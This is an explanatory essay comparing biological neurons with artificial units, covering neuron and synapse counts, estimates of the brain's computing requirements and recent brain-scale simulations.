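# Does the brain need complex neurons? Redundancy, adaptability and the computing cost of biological neurons

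## Real neurons, artificial units and the numbers involved

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives electrical and chemical signals from other cells and sends out its own. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each with branches, molecular pumps and gates, and often thousands of points of contact with other cells. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, is named after neurons but made of far simpler parts called artificial units. Each unit multiplies some numbers by other numbers, adds up the results and applies one simple function to the total.

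Networks of these simple units now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, so it is puzzling that the brain uses billions of such complicated cells. Thinking may need the complexity, or the complexity may have other causes, such as the need to survive damage and to keep learning for a lifetime, or the limits on what evolution could build.

### How a signal passes through a neuron

A typical neuron has a cell body, called the soma. Branches called dendrites grow from the soma and receive most of the cell's input. A long fibre called the axon also grows from the soma and carries the cell's output away. The axon splits at its far end, and each tip meets another cell, usually on a dendrite, at a junction called a synapse, where a very thin gap separates the two cells. Pumps in the neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride ions different inside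 and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Most of the processes described below are changes in this voltage or consequences of those changes.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the standard account of how one neuron signals another in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote for a grant-making foundation. In this account, a brief electrical pulse, or spike, arrives at the tip of the sending neuron's axon and opens channels that let calcium in. The calcium can cause small sacs to merge with the membrane and release neurotransmitter molecules into the gap between the two neurons.

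The chance that a spike releases transmitter at a single release site ranges from below 10% to above 90%. Having many release sites in one synapse can make the connection dependable, and some human synapses seem suited to reliable transmission. The review *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* describes excitatory synapses in one deep layer that have large release zones and bigger stocks of transmitter sacs than researchers have reported in other species.

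The neurotransmitter crosses the gap and binds to receptors on the receiving dendrite. Ion channels open, current flows, and the local voltage moves a little towards the level at which the cell fires (excitation) or away from it (inhibition). The expected size of this voltage change is the strength of the synapse. That strength changes with the past activity of the two cells, and this ability to change, called plasticity, is a large part of how brains learn.

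The current then has to reach the soma. In their review of brain-inspired computing, *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) compare each dendritic branch to a leaky electrical cable. A signal that starts far from the soma arrives later and weaker than one that starts close to it. The branches also contain their own voltage-sensitive channels. One kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor, passes much more current when the voltage around it is already raised, so inputs that arrive close together can reinforce one another well before they reach the soma. Researchers disagree about how much computing this amounts to.

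The contributions that reach the soma add up. If the voltage there reaches a threshold, another set of channels opens and ions rush in, producing a new spike in which the voltage jumps and then falls back. Spikes are roughly all or nothing, so a stronger input produces more spikes, not larger ones. The spike travels down the axon and into its branches, and the sequence starts again at each synapse.

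Even this account leaves out several processes. Neurons also release substances that drift through the surrounding tissue and alter the behaviour of groups of cells. Some neurons exchange current directly through pores. The electric field around an active neuron may affect its neighbours, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may take part in signalling. Carlsmith lists all of these and stresses that little is known about what most of them contribute.

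### The artificial unit

The whole of an artificial unit fits on one line:

y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

The xᵢ are the inputs, each wᵢ is the weight on one input, b is a constant called the bias, f is a simple fixed function and y is the output. Suppose a unit has inputs of 1, 0.5 and 2, weights of 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3, and a bias of −0.5. The three products are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, and adding the bias gives 0.7. A common choice of f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is 0.7. If the first input drops from 1 to 0, the total becomes −0.1 and the output is 0. The calculation takes three multiplications, three additions and one comparison.

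The artificial unit descends from a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), they were trying to describe the nervous system and treated each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. Later designs, beginning with the perceptron, a learning machine of the 1950s, gave the inputs weights that training could adjust.

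The parts of an artificial unit correspond loosely to biology. A weight stands for the strength of a synapse, the bias for how readily the cell fires, and the inputs and output for firing rates (the number of spikes a neuron produces in a given time). Carlsmith points out that a rate takes several spikes to express, whereas a single spike is either present or absent, so the cell only has to add the weight when a spike arrives, without multiplying.

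Neuroscientists also have a simplified model that works in much the same way, called the "integrate-and-fire" neuron. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* explains that this neuron adds up its excitatory input, subtracts its inhibitory input and fires if the result exceeds a threshold. It is a point neuron, a model without dendrites in which all inputs meet in one place.

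The formula leaves out where on the cell an input lands, exactly when it arrives, and the chance that transmission fails. Patel and colleagues call perceptrons "dramatic oversimplifications" of real neurons. That is plainly correct as a description of the cell, but it doesn't follow that a network loses anything by the simplification.

### How many neurons, synapses and spikes

For years textbooks said the brain had 100 billion neurons, usually without a reference. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that when the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and a colleague asked senior researchers about the figure in 2007, most thought the matter settled, but none could name an original source. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo and colleagues published the estimate that has largely replaced the 100 billion figure. They broke brain tissue down into a uniform suspension, counted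 the cell nuclei in samples of it, and used a marker protein to tell neurons from other cells. They found an average of 86 billion neurons and about as many non-neuronal cells.

That average comes from the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, the mathematician Alain Goriely (2024) worked backwards from the published mean and range to the individual counts, which are about 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion. Their standard deviation is 8.1 billion, and dividing by the square root of four gives a standard error of about 4 billion. For a sample this small, the 95% margin is 3.18 times the standard error, or 13 billion either way, so Goriely put the average for men between 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he could find used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84, and the same arithmetic gives a range of 61 to 73 billion.

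The two ranges barely touch, and nobody has a good explanation. The women's brains were lighter, and scaling their average in proportion to weight would raise it from 67 to 79 billion neurons. But among the five, heavier brains did not consistently have more neurons, and the second lightest had the most. Age might matter, as might an unnoticed difference in how the two groups handled the tissue. Goriely concluded that the number is not known. Roberto Lent, who helped develop the counting method and whose group counted the women's brains, disagreed. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the figure but recommended caution in using it, and stressed how difficult it is to do such work on human brains after death.

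Goriely has the stronger statistical argument, because a sample of nine brains supports an estimate of "somewhere between 60 and 100 billion" neurons but not a much more precise one. The disagreement matters little for comparing brains with machines, though, since it amounts to a factor of less than two and the figures for synapses and firing rates are much less certain.

About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, which makes up only a tenth of the brain's mass. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer part on which language and planning depend, has 82% of the mass but only about 16 billion neurons, or 19%. The rest of the brain has around a billion. The cortical figure is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, compares three studies whose averages were 10.2, 16.5 and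 21 billion, with very wide variation between individuals in each.

Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope. Carlsmith found that most estimates for the whole brain fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ (100 trillion to a quadrillion), or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. Direct measurements exist for the neocortex, which is nearly all of the human cortex. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion in five young men, and a later overview, *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003), rounds the figure to 150 trillion.

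Extending the neocortical estimate to the whole brain takes some guesswork. The neocortex is about 80% of the brain by volume but uses only about 44% of its energy. If the number of synapses is proportional to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex, and if it is proportional to energy use, about 2.3 times. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* applies these ratios to a slightly lower neocortical figure of 140 trillion and estimates that the whole brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses.

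Synapse counts from newer microscopy still vary widely. Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, mapped a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy, and found about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Glia outnumbered neurons two to one, so the sample held at most 19,000 neurons, with roughly 8,000 synapses for each. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* gives densities for other samples of human cortex equivalent to 410 to 490 million synapses per cubic millimetre, about three times as many. Differences in the tissue and in the methods used to identify synapses may each explain some of the gap.

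Dividing 180 to 320 trillion synapses by 86 billion neurons gives an average of 2,000 to 4,000 per neuron, but hardly any neurons are close to that average. Most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have only a handful of synapses. Purkinje cells, also in the cerebellum, have up to 200,000. Neocortical neurons average about 7,000, and a single pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory type in the cortex, can form about 30,000, according to *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches*. An artificial unit with a few thousand weights therefore does not obviously have fewer connections than a neuron, but the two differ in what happens at each connection and between connections.

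Neurons are also quiet most of the time. Some can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living brains usually show between one spike every 100 seconds and ten spikes a second. Even these rates may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may miss them.

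The brain's energy supply provides a separate check on firing rates. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 how much energy spikes use and concluded that the human cortex has enough for an average of about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or 0.94 on assumptions that lower the energy used per spike. Carlsmith gives these metabolic estimates the most weight and uses a range of 0.1 to 1 spike a second, although the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to assume 1 to 10. Estimates of how much computing the brain does usually start by multiplying the firing rate by the number of synapses.

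### Three questions that often get mixed up

People comparing brains with AI systems tend to mix up three questions: how many units there are, how complicated each one is, and what that complexity is for. Answering one of these helps very little in answering the others.

In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times as many as in a human brain. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, and the cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third as many as the human cortex. The total therefore explains little on its own, and anyone who links ability to the number of neurons has to specify which neurons they mean.

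The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. The number of neurons can hardly have been the obstacle. A wiring map does not show how strong each connection is or what each neuron does with its input, and these details are part of how complicated a single neuron is.

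A neuron could be extremely hard to describe and predict without its complexity adding anything to the brain's ability to think. A hospital's backup generator, for example, is complicated and important, but it does not diagnose patients.

There are three broad views of the neuron's complexity, and more than one could be partly right. The first is that simple units are enough, because a neuron contributes to thought only through the signals it sends to other cells, and a simple rule with well-chosen connection strengths can stand in for whatever produces those signals. The second is that each neuron is a powerful computer, whose dendrites do so much processing that one pyramidal neuron is equivalent to a small network of artificial units. The third is that neurons are complex because they are living cells that evolved. On this view, much of their machinery is there because a cell has to grow,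 feed itself, cope with noise and injury, and keep learning for decades, needs that a manufactured computer either lacks or meets in other ways.

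## How much computing the brain's neuron and synapse counts imply

Engineers commonly measure a computer's speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations it performs each second. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Estimates for the brain run from about 10¹² to more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, a billionfold spread. Most of that spread comes from disagreement about how much of a neuron's machinery the calculation has to include, and little comes from uncertainty about the number of neurons and synapses.

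In 2020, Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any mental task that a human brain can do, given the right software. The minimum might be far lower. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter account of the same work, compares the problem to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one, which gives a sufficient number of bricks but not the minimum.

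### From synapses and spikes to FLOP/s

The estimate starts from the signals that pass between cells and leaves out anything inside a neuron that does not affect those signals. The total has three parts: ordinary signalling by spikes, learning, and all other forms of signalling.

For the first part, Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses by the firing rate:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second

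Each event then costs between 1 and 100 FLOPs:

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs per event = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The simplest model needs only one FLOP per arriving spike, for a single addition. The upper figure allows for complications, such as neighbouring inputs that reinforce one another.

The number of synaptic events is fairly certain. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, estimate that a patch of cortex with a surface smaller than a square millimetre can produce a billion synaptic events a second. At that rate, the whole human cortex, at roughly 200,000 square millimetres, would produce about 2 × 10¹⁴ events a second, well inside the range. The number of FLOPs per event is much less certain, because no measurement fixes it at 100 rather than 10 or 10,000.

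A neuron also has to "decide" when to fire. The leaky integrate-and-fire model, a point neuron whose voltage drains away when input stops, shows how little arithmetic this can take. If V is the voltage, V_rest its resting level, I the input and τ a constant that sets how quickly the voltage drains, then

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + I

A computer can follow this equation in small steps of length Δt:

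V_next = V + (Δt/τ) × (V_rest − V + I)

Each step takes one subtraction, two additions and one multiplication, plus a check on whether V has reached the threshold. With one-millisecond steps, the four arithmetic operations come to 4,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a brain of 100 billion neurons (the round number Carlsmith uses). Carlsmith's own range is 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The upper end is enough for a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the currents through separate types of ion channel. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think that much detail is unnecessary.

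These step-by-step sums are approximations, and simulating even the leaky neuron very accurately can take a lot of computing. In *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations*, Fono, Wedlich and colleagues (2026) proved that, if a standard but unproved assumption of complexity theory holds, the computing time for some inputs grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits required. They did not construct such an input, and they note that the effect may be negligible when low accuracy is enough. Low accuracy is probably enough for a brain, since many synapses are so unreliable.

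Learning adds an uncertain amount of computing. Many of the changes involved in learning are slower than signalling, so Carlsmith suspects they need fewer FLOP/s, and several models of learning fit within the same range. Other forms of signalling, such as drifting chemicals and electric fields, tend to be slower, less precisely aimed or rarer than spikes. Carlsmith therefore expects them to add little computing, even if some matter a great deal to how the brain works.

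Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. Both are personal judgements, formed after conversations with more than 30 experts, and Carlsmith warns that the choice of experts may have favoured low estimates.

By current standards, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is modest. In 2020, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 could reach 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten could have done the arithmetic. The fastest supercomputer in the June 2026 ranking, China's LineShine, sustained 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard test, according to Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026). That is about 2,000 times the 10¹⁵ figure.

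### How the neuron model changes the total

In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep network, one with several layers of artificial units, to predict when a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron would fire. Running that network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If every neuron in the brain needed one, the total would be

10¹¹ neurons × 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

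A total of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s allows each neuron 10,000 FLOP/s. The deep network uses two million times as much per neuron, although both estimates assume the same numbers of neurons and synapses and the same firing rates. LineShine is 2,000 times as fast as the lower total requires, but about 900 times too slow for the higher one.

Part of the increase comes from running the calculation more often. In the simplest model, a synapse needs no computation until a spike arrives, which happens at most about once a second. The deep network recalculates its output every millisecond, using around 20 million FLOPs each time, even if the cell has received nothing new. Updating every synapse in the brain once a millisecond would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, even at one operation per update. The rest comes from the size of the network, which may reflect how hard the cell is to imitate more than how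 much work the cell does.

A high total is therefore not evidence that thinking needs complex neurons, because reaching 2 × 10²¹ requires assuming from the start that the fine detail of each cell's behaviour matters. Assuming that most of it does not matter gives 10¹⁵.

The AI researcher Tim Dettmers had reached a similar total, 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, in a 2015 blog post. He compared each neuron to a convolutional network, a kind of AI system that applies small grids of weights across its input. Dendrites can produce their own electrical spikes, which amplify the signals in nearby branches. Dettmers likened this to a step in convolutional networks that keeps only the strongest of several neighbouring values.

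Dettmers based the filter sizes on anatomy. A granule cell in the cerebellum has about four dendrites. Dettmers gave each dendrite three branches and followed the signal over five time steps, so the filter was 3 × 4 × 5, or 60 weights. A Purkinje cell has about 1,000 dendrites, and its filter was 10 × 1,000 × 5, or 50,000 weights. Dettmers called the total a lower bound because it left out changes in proteins and genes, the shape of the dendritic tree and glia, among other things.

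The weak step is the choice of convolution. As Dettmers acknowledges, brain simulators follow the currents in a neuron with a method that needs much less computing and is still accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real cells. Dettmers preferred convolution because a network built from it can learn useful things, which is a reason to use it in AI but doesn't show that a neuron performs that many operations. It is also odd that the estimate puts nearly all the computing in the cerebellum, since Dettmers credits the cerebrum with almost all the important functions. If Dettmers is right about the cerebrum, a computer could leave out most of the 10²¹ operations and still perform most of those functions.

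Dettmers's more general argument is harder to dismiss. The brain uses so much energy that evolution should have removed any waste, so it would be rash to expect engineers to find a much more efficient way to do the same work. But evolution selected for saving energy rather than FLOPs. A process that uses almost no energy in a cell, such as the spread of current along a branch, can take a digital computer a great deal of arithmetic to reproduce. Carlsmith also points out that evolution had to work with slow, unreliable parts and could never redesign the brain from scratch, so better designs may exist.

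### Estimates from the retina, energy and communication

Some researchers have tried to avoid modelling neurons. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job seemed clear. He took that job to be detecting edges and motion, which a computer could do with about 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Carlsmith shows that Moravec's figure therefore scales up to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ calculations a second.

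The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate where a moving object is going, signal that an expected stimulus is missing and adapt to different levels of light. Deep networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the same scaling gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith is very unsure of these figures, and the networks may use many more operations than the task requires. This approach leads to the same kind of disagreement as neuron models do, because researchers must still decide how much of the retina's behaviour to reproduce. The retina is also more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience, so it may not represent the whole brain well.

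Physics offers a possible ceiling. According to a principle that Rolf Landauer put forward in 1961, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

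If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do the equivalent of at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, but thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more computing than this kind of limit allows. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted were quite confident of that.

One gap in the argument is that a computer can in principle calculate without erasing anything. A more serious gap is that the principle limits what the brain does, but simulating a physical process digitally can take any number of operations. Water splashing in a glass erases few bits in any useful sense, yet simulating the splash in detail would take a supercomputer a long time. The argument therefore sets an upper limit on the brain's own information processing, which applies to a computer only if it can do the same processing about as directly.

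The deep-network total of 2 × 10²¹ is below the ceiling, so Landauer's principle does not rule it out. But a brain that performed that many operations would be within a factor of four of the minimum energy physically possible, which would be remarkable for tissue that spends much of its energy pumping ions back across membranes.

Counting messages instead of arithmetic operations removes one source of disagreement. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) uses a test that measures how many links in a network a computer can follow each second. One spike crossing one synapse counts as following one link. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and neurons firing 0.1 to 2 times a second, the brain follows between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links a second. The record for a computer at the time was 2.3 × 10¹³, so the brain was between about as fast as the best machine and about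 30 times faster.

Grace's figure is nearly the same quantity as Carlsmith's count of synaptic events before the multiplication by 1 to 100 FLOPs. Omitting that step makes the estimate tighter, because it requires no assumption about how many FLOPs a synaptic event takes, but it also leaves out anything a neuron does between receiving a signal and sending one.

### What brain-scale simulations have run

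Simulations give a more direct idea of the computing required, since running one means choosing a neuron model and paying for the computer time. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for copying a whole brain in software gives estimates for several levels of detail. A model of the average activity of groups of neurons would need about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a network of individual spiking neurons about 10¹⁸. Simulating the electrical behaviour of each cell's branches would take about 10²², and tracking how protein complexes are distributed inside the cells about 10³⁰. Nobody knows which level is sufficient, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still lists this among the field's central unresolved questions.

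The most detailed of the recent large simulations models a mouse's cortex. GeekWire reported in November 2025 that researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle had run it on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model represents each neuron as a tree of hundreds of connected compartments, and the full machine took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, called that speed impressive because such detailed models often run thousands of times slower than real time.

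The neurons are less detailed than the number of compartments suggests. The website for Neulite, the software the team used, describes them as "perisomatic". Such models put the voltage-sensitive channels around the soma and leave the dendrites as passive cables, so they lack the local reinforcement that NMDA receptors and dendritic spikes provide. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the simulation also lacks plasticity, the effects of chemicals that adjust whole groups of cells, and a detailed representation of what the animal senses.

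*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the mouse simulation. If that speed belongs to the run that took 32 seconds to simulate one second, each simulated second required 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or 26 billion for each of the 9 million neurons. At the same level of detail, simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would require roughly 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

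This nearly equals the total from the deep network, although the match is partly luck. The cerebellum's many granule cells would need much less computing than cortical neurons. Still, two very different ways of reproducing a cell's electrical behaviour in detail both take tens of billions of operations a second, far more than the 10,000 per cell that a total of 10¹⁵ allows.

Larger simulations use simpler neurons. Golosio and colleagues simulated 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex with point neurons on 32 graphics chips, and the simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time. They also ran a randomly connected network of 230 million point neurons on 1,024 chips of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. From its memory use, they calculated that the European machine JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of the human cortex. This figure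 is an extrapolation, since the largest network in the study was about a ninetieth of that size. Futurism nevertheless reported that the team had demonstrated that JUPITER could run the full-size network.

Two other groups have simulated as many neurons as the whole human brain contains. The earlier project, the Digital Brain, used 14,012 graphics chips. In September 2026, Feng and colleagues described a simulation of 86 billion spiking neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine machine, which sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s during the run.

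| What the simulation covered | Neuron model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex (GeekWire) | Hundreds of compartments each | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes |
| Macaque visual areas (Golosio and colleagues) | Point neurons | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 graphics chips |
| Random network (Golosio and colleagues) | Point neurons | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | Leonardo, 1,024 graphics chips |
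| Human brain, Digital Brain project | Point neurons | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips |
| Human brain (Feng and colleagues) | Spiking neurons | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes |

The figure of 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is the speed at which the machine worked, not the computing power of a brain made of simple neurons. As with the mouse, multiplying this speed by the number of seconds the machine needed to simulate one second of brain activity gives the number of floating-point operations used to simulate that second.

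The figure is also only about 1% of LineShine's speed on the standard test, and the mouse simulation used under 2% of Fugaku's. Both machines probably spent most of their time moving data. Spikes travel to thousands of scattered destinations in very small messages. These averaged 357 bytes on LineShine, but the links between its nodes work best with packets of several thousand bytes. Storing the connections is also difficult, so Feng and colleagues' program regenerates synapses from a fixed rule as needed. For large simulations of mammal brains, Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the connections between processors as the main hardware limits, ahead of arithmetic. Estimates in FLOP/s count only arithmetic, so they leave out memory and communication.

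### Simulating a brain and doing what it does

Zanichelli and colleagues define a simulation, in the strict sense, as a copy that matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation as one that matches them by reproducing the internal causes down to a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on somebody's diary is their example of a simulation. It might copy the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the real memory or report that there was none.

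A computer that could do everything people do, without copying any particular person, would need neither the right memories nor the right internal causes. Carlsmith's estimate is for this third possibility, which could take much less computing than an emulation. Someone who didn't know what a computer chip was for might estimate its computing power by counting its transistors, multiplying by how often each one switches, and treating every switch as at least one FLOP. The result would be far above the chip's actual FLOP/s, because a single multiplication takes many switches. Carlsmith lists this kind of error as one reason the brain's computing might turn out to be equivalent to less than 10¹³ FLOP/s.

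A simulation can also match the brain's neuron and synapse counts without having any of its abilities. The LineShine model takes its large-scale wiring from brain scans, which cannot show individual synapses, so the program fills those in by rule. Nobody has measured the strengths of the 100 trillion synapses in any human brain, and without them there is no reason to expect a simulated brain to know a language or recognise a face. Feng and colleagues intend the model for studying brain disorders and testing possible treatments. Speaking about the mouse simulation, Arkhipov told GeekWire that being able to run a brain model does not make it complete or accurate.

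Vision gives some idea of how much more computing it may take to model neurons in detail than to do the task they perform. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOPs to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories. People can recognise around ten images a second, and at that rate the network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith estimates that the human visual cortex has between 1% and 10% of the brain's neurons. Modelling each of those neurons with a deep network would take between 2 × 10¹⁹ and 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, billions of times as much as EfficientNet-B2 needs.

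The comparison makes the network look better than it is, because the network works from smaller images than the eye supplies and makes mistakes on altered pictures that would not confuse a person. The visual cortex also helps to guide movement, predicts what will happen next and keeps learning. Some of the gap in computing is therefore due to work that the network does not do. The rest is the extra computing needed to imitate cells in detail, and nobody has yet worked out how large each part is.

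## The view that simple units are enough

People who hold this view accept that neurons are complicated, but they think most of the computing in a detailed brain simulation reproduces details that don't matter to thought.

### Only signals reach other cells

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out anything inside a neuron that doesn't affect its signals, and the simple-unit view starts from the same reasoning. Suppose a protein inside a neuron changes shape a thousand times a second, but the neuron sends exactly the same signals with or without these changes. No other cell can react to them, so they don't affect what the person says or does.

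Carlsmith, who credits the idea to the AI researcher Dario Amodei, concludes that a model can take over a cell's role if it turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones, whatever else it leaves out. A set of such models, one for each cell, can perform the brain's tasks. The models can omit most of the machinery that feeds and repairs a cell, because a program can assume that the cell is in working order.

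The remaining part may still be complex, because a neuron's output could depend on its input in a very complicated way. Learning changes that dependence, so the remaining part also includes any process that alters how the cell will respond next week.

Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought the small amount of information passing through a neuron suggested that the neuron follows a simple rule. A cell with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second timed to the nearest millisecond, takes in roughly 10,000 to 100,000 bits a second and might send out about ten. Carlsmith suspects this is a good argument but notes that a problem with a short input and a short answer can still take a huge amount of computation. Finding the two prime factors of the number RSA-240, which fits into about 800 bits, took about 900 years of processor time. The argument also seems to prove too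 much. The neuroscientist Markus Meister put the output of various human movements at 10 to 40 bits a second, and nobody concludes from this that the whole brain follows a simple rule.

Two other experts pointed to evolution. The earliest neurons probably did very basic jobs, evolution tends to recombine old parts, and human neurons don't look very different from those of much simpler animals. That would suggest that intelligence grew through changes in the number and arrangement of cells. But Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, told Carlsmith that evolution works by adding complexity, so modern neurons may be complex even if the earliest ones were simple.

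Engineers can replace the function f in the units of an artificial network with a quite different one, and the network usually still learns. The exact way a neuron turns its input into spikes may matter just as little. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, found it hard to think of any calculation for which the Hodgkin-Huxley equations would be a better building block than something simpler. That is weak evidence, though, since the brain may use such a component in ways that engineers have not thought of.

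### What a network of simple units can compute

The universal approximation theorem gives a more general reason to think simple units could be enough. Take any continuous function F of a fixed number of inputs, with each input limited to a finite range, and choose any margin of error ε greater than zero. Then some network with a single layer of N artificial units satisfies

|F(x) − Σ aⱼ f(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)| < ε

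for every permitted input x. Here wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and bias of unit j, and aⱼ is the weight on its output. George Cybenko published one of the first proofs in 1989, for units with an S-shaped f. Later proofs extended the result to almost any f that is not a polynomial.

A case with one input shows why this works. If f turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, each unit can add one bend to a line, so ten units can produce a line made of ten straight pieces. The network can approximate the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 by joining evenly spaced points on it. With N pieces, the largest error is 1/(4N²), which is 0.0025 for ten units and 0.000025 for a hundred.

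The theorem also implies that if a neuron's response is a continuous function of its recent inputs, a network of artificial units can approximate it to any desired accuracy. Any ability that complex neurons give a brain could therefore also come from simple units. But complex neurons might let the brain do the same work with fewer parts, less energy or less practice.

The theorem does not show how many units a task needs. Dividing the range of each input into ten steps gives ten cells for one input, 100 for two and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for a neuron with 1,000 synapses. Useful functions usually have far more structure than this worst case, and arranging units in several layers can greatly reduce the number needed. The theorem also does not show whether a network can learn the function. Suitable weights exist, but a brain or a training program has to find them from limited experience.

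Scott Alexander, in *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, quotes a friend who points out that sums of sine waves, polynomials and chains of straight lines can also approximate any continuous function over an interval. The fact that artificial units can do this is therefore not evidence that the brain is made of similar units. The theorem shows what is possible in principle, and the remaining disagreement is about how much computation it takes.

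### Complicated mechanisms with simple jobs

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks reproducing what neurons do takes little computation, because a mechanism can be far more complicated than the useful thing it does. An accurate physical description of a transistor takes many equations, yet in a digital chip the transistor acts as a switch. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes points out that a laptop can multiply two numbers directly, in a few clock cycles, or simulate a pocket calculator multiplying them. The simulation gives the same answer but is vastly slower, because it has to follow thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors from moment to moment.

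Byrnes later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011, a programmer trying to write a perfectly faithful software copy struggled to make it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, 1,000 times the console's clock speed. Yet players in the 1990s had happily used less exact copies on 25-megahertz machines, only about eight times the console's clock speed. Those copies needed patches for particular games and sometimes got pixels wrong, but people were clearly playing the same games.

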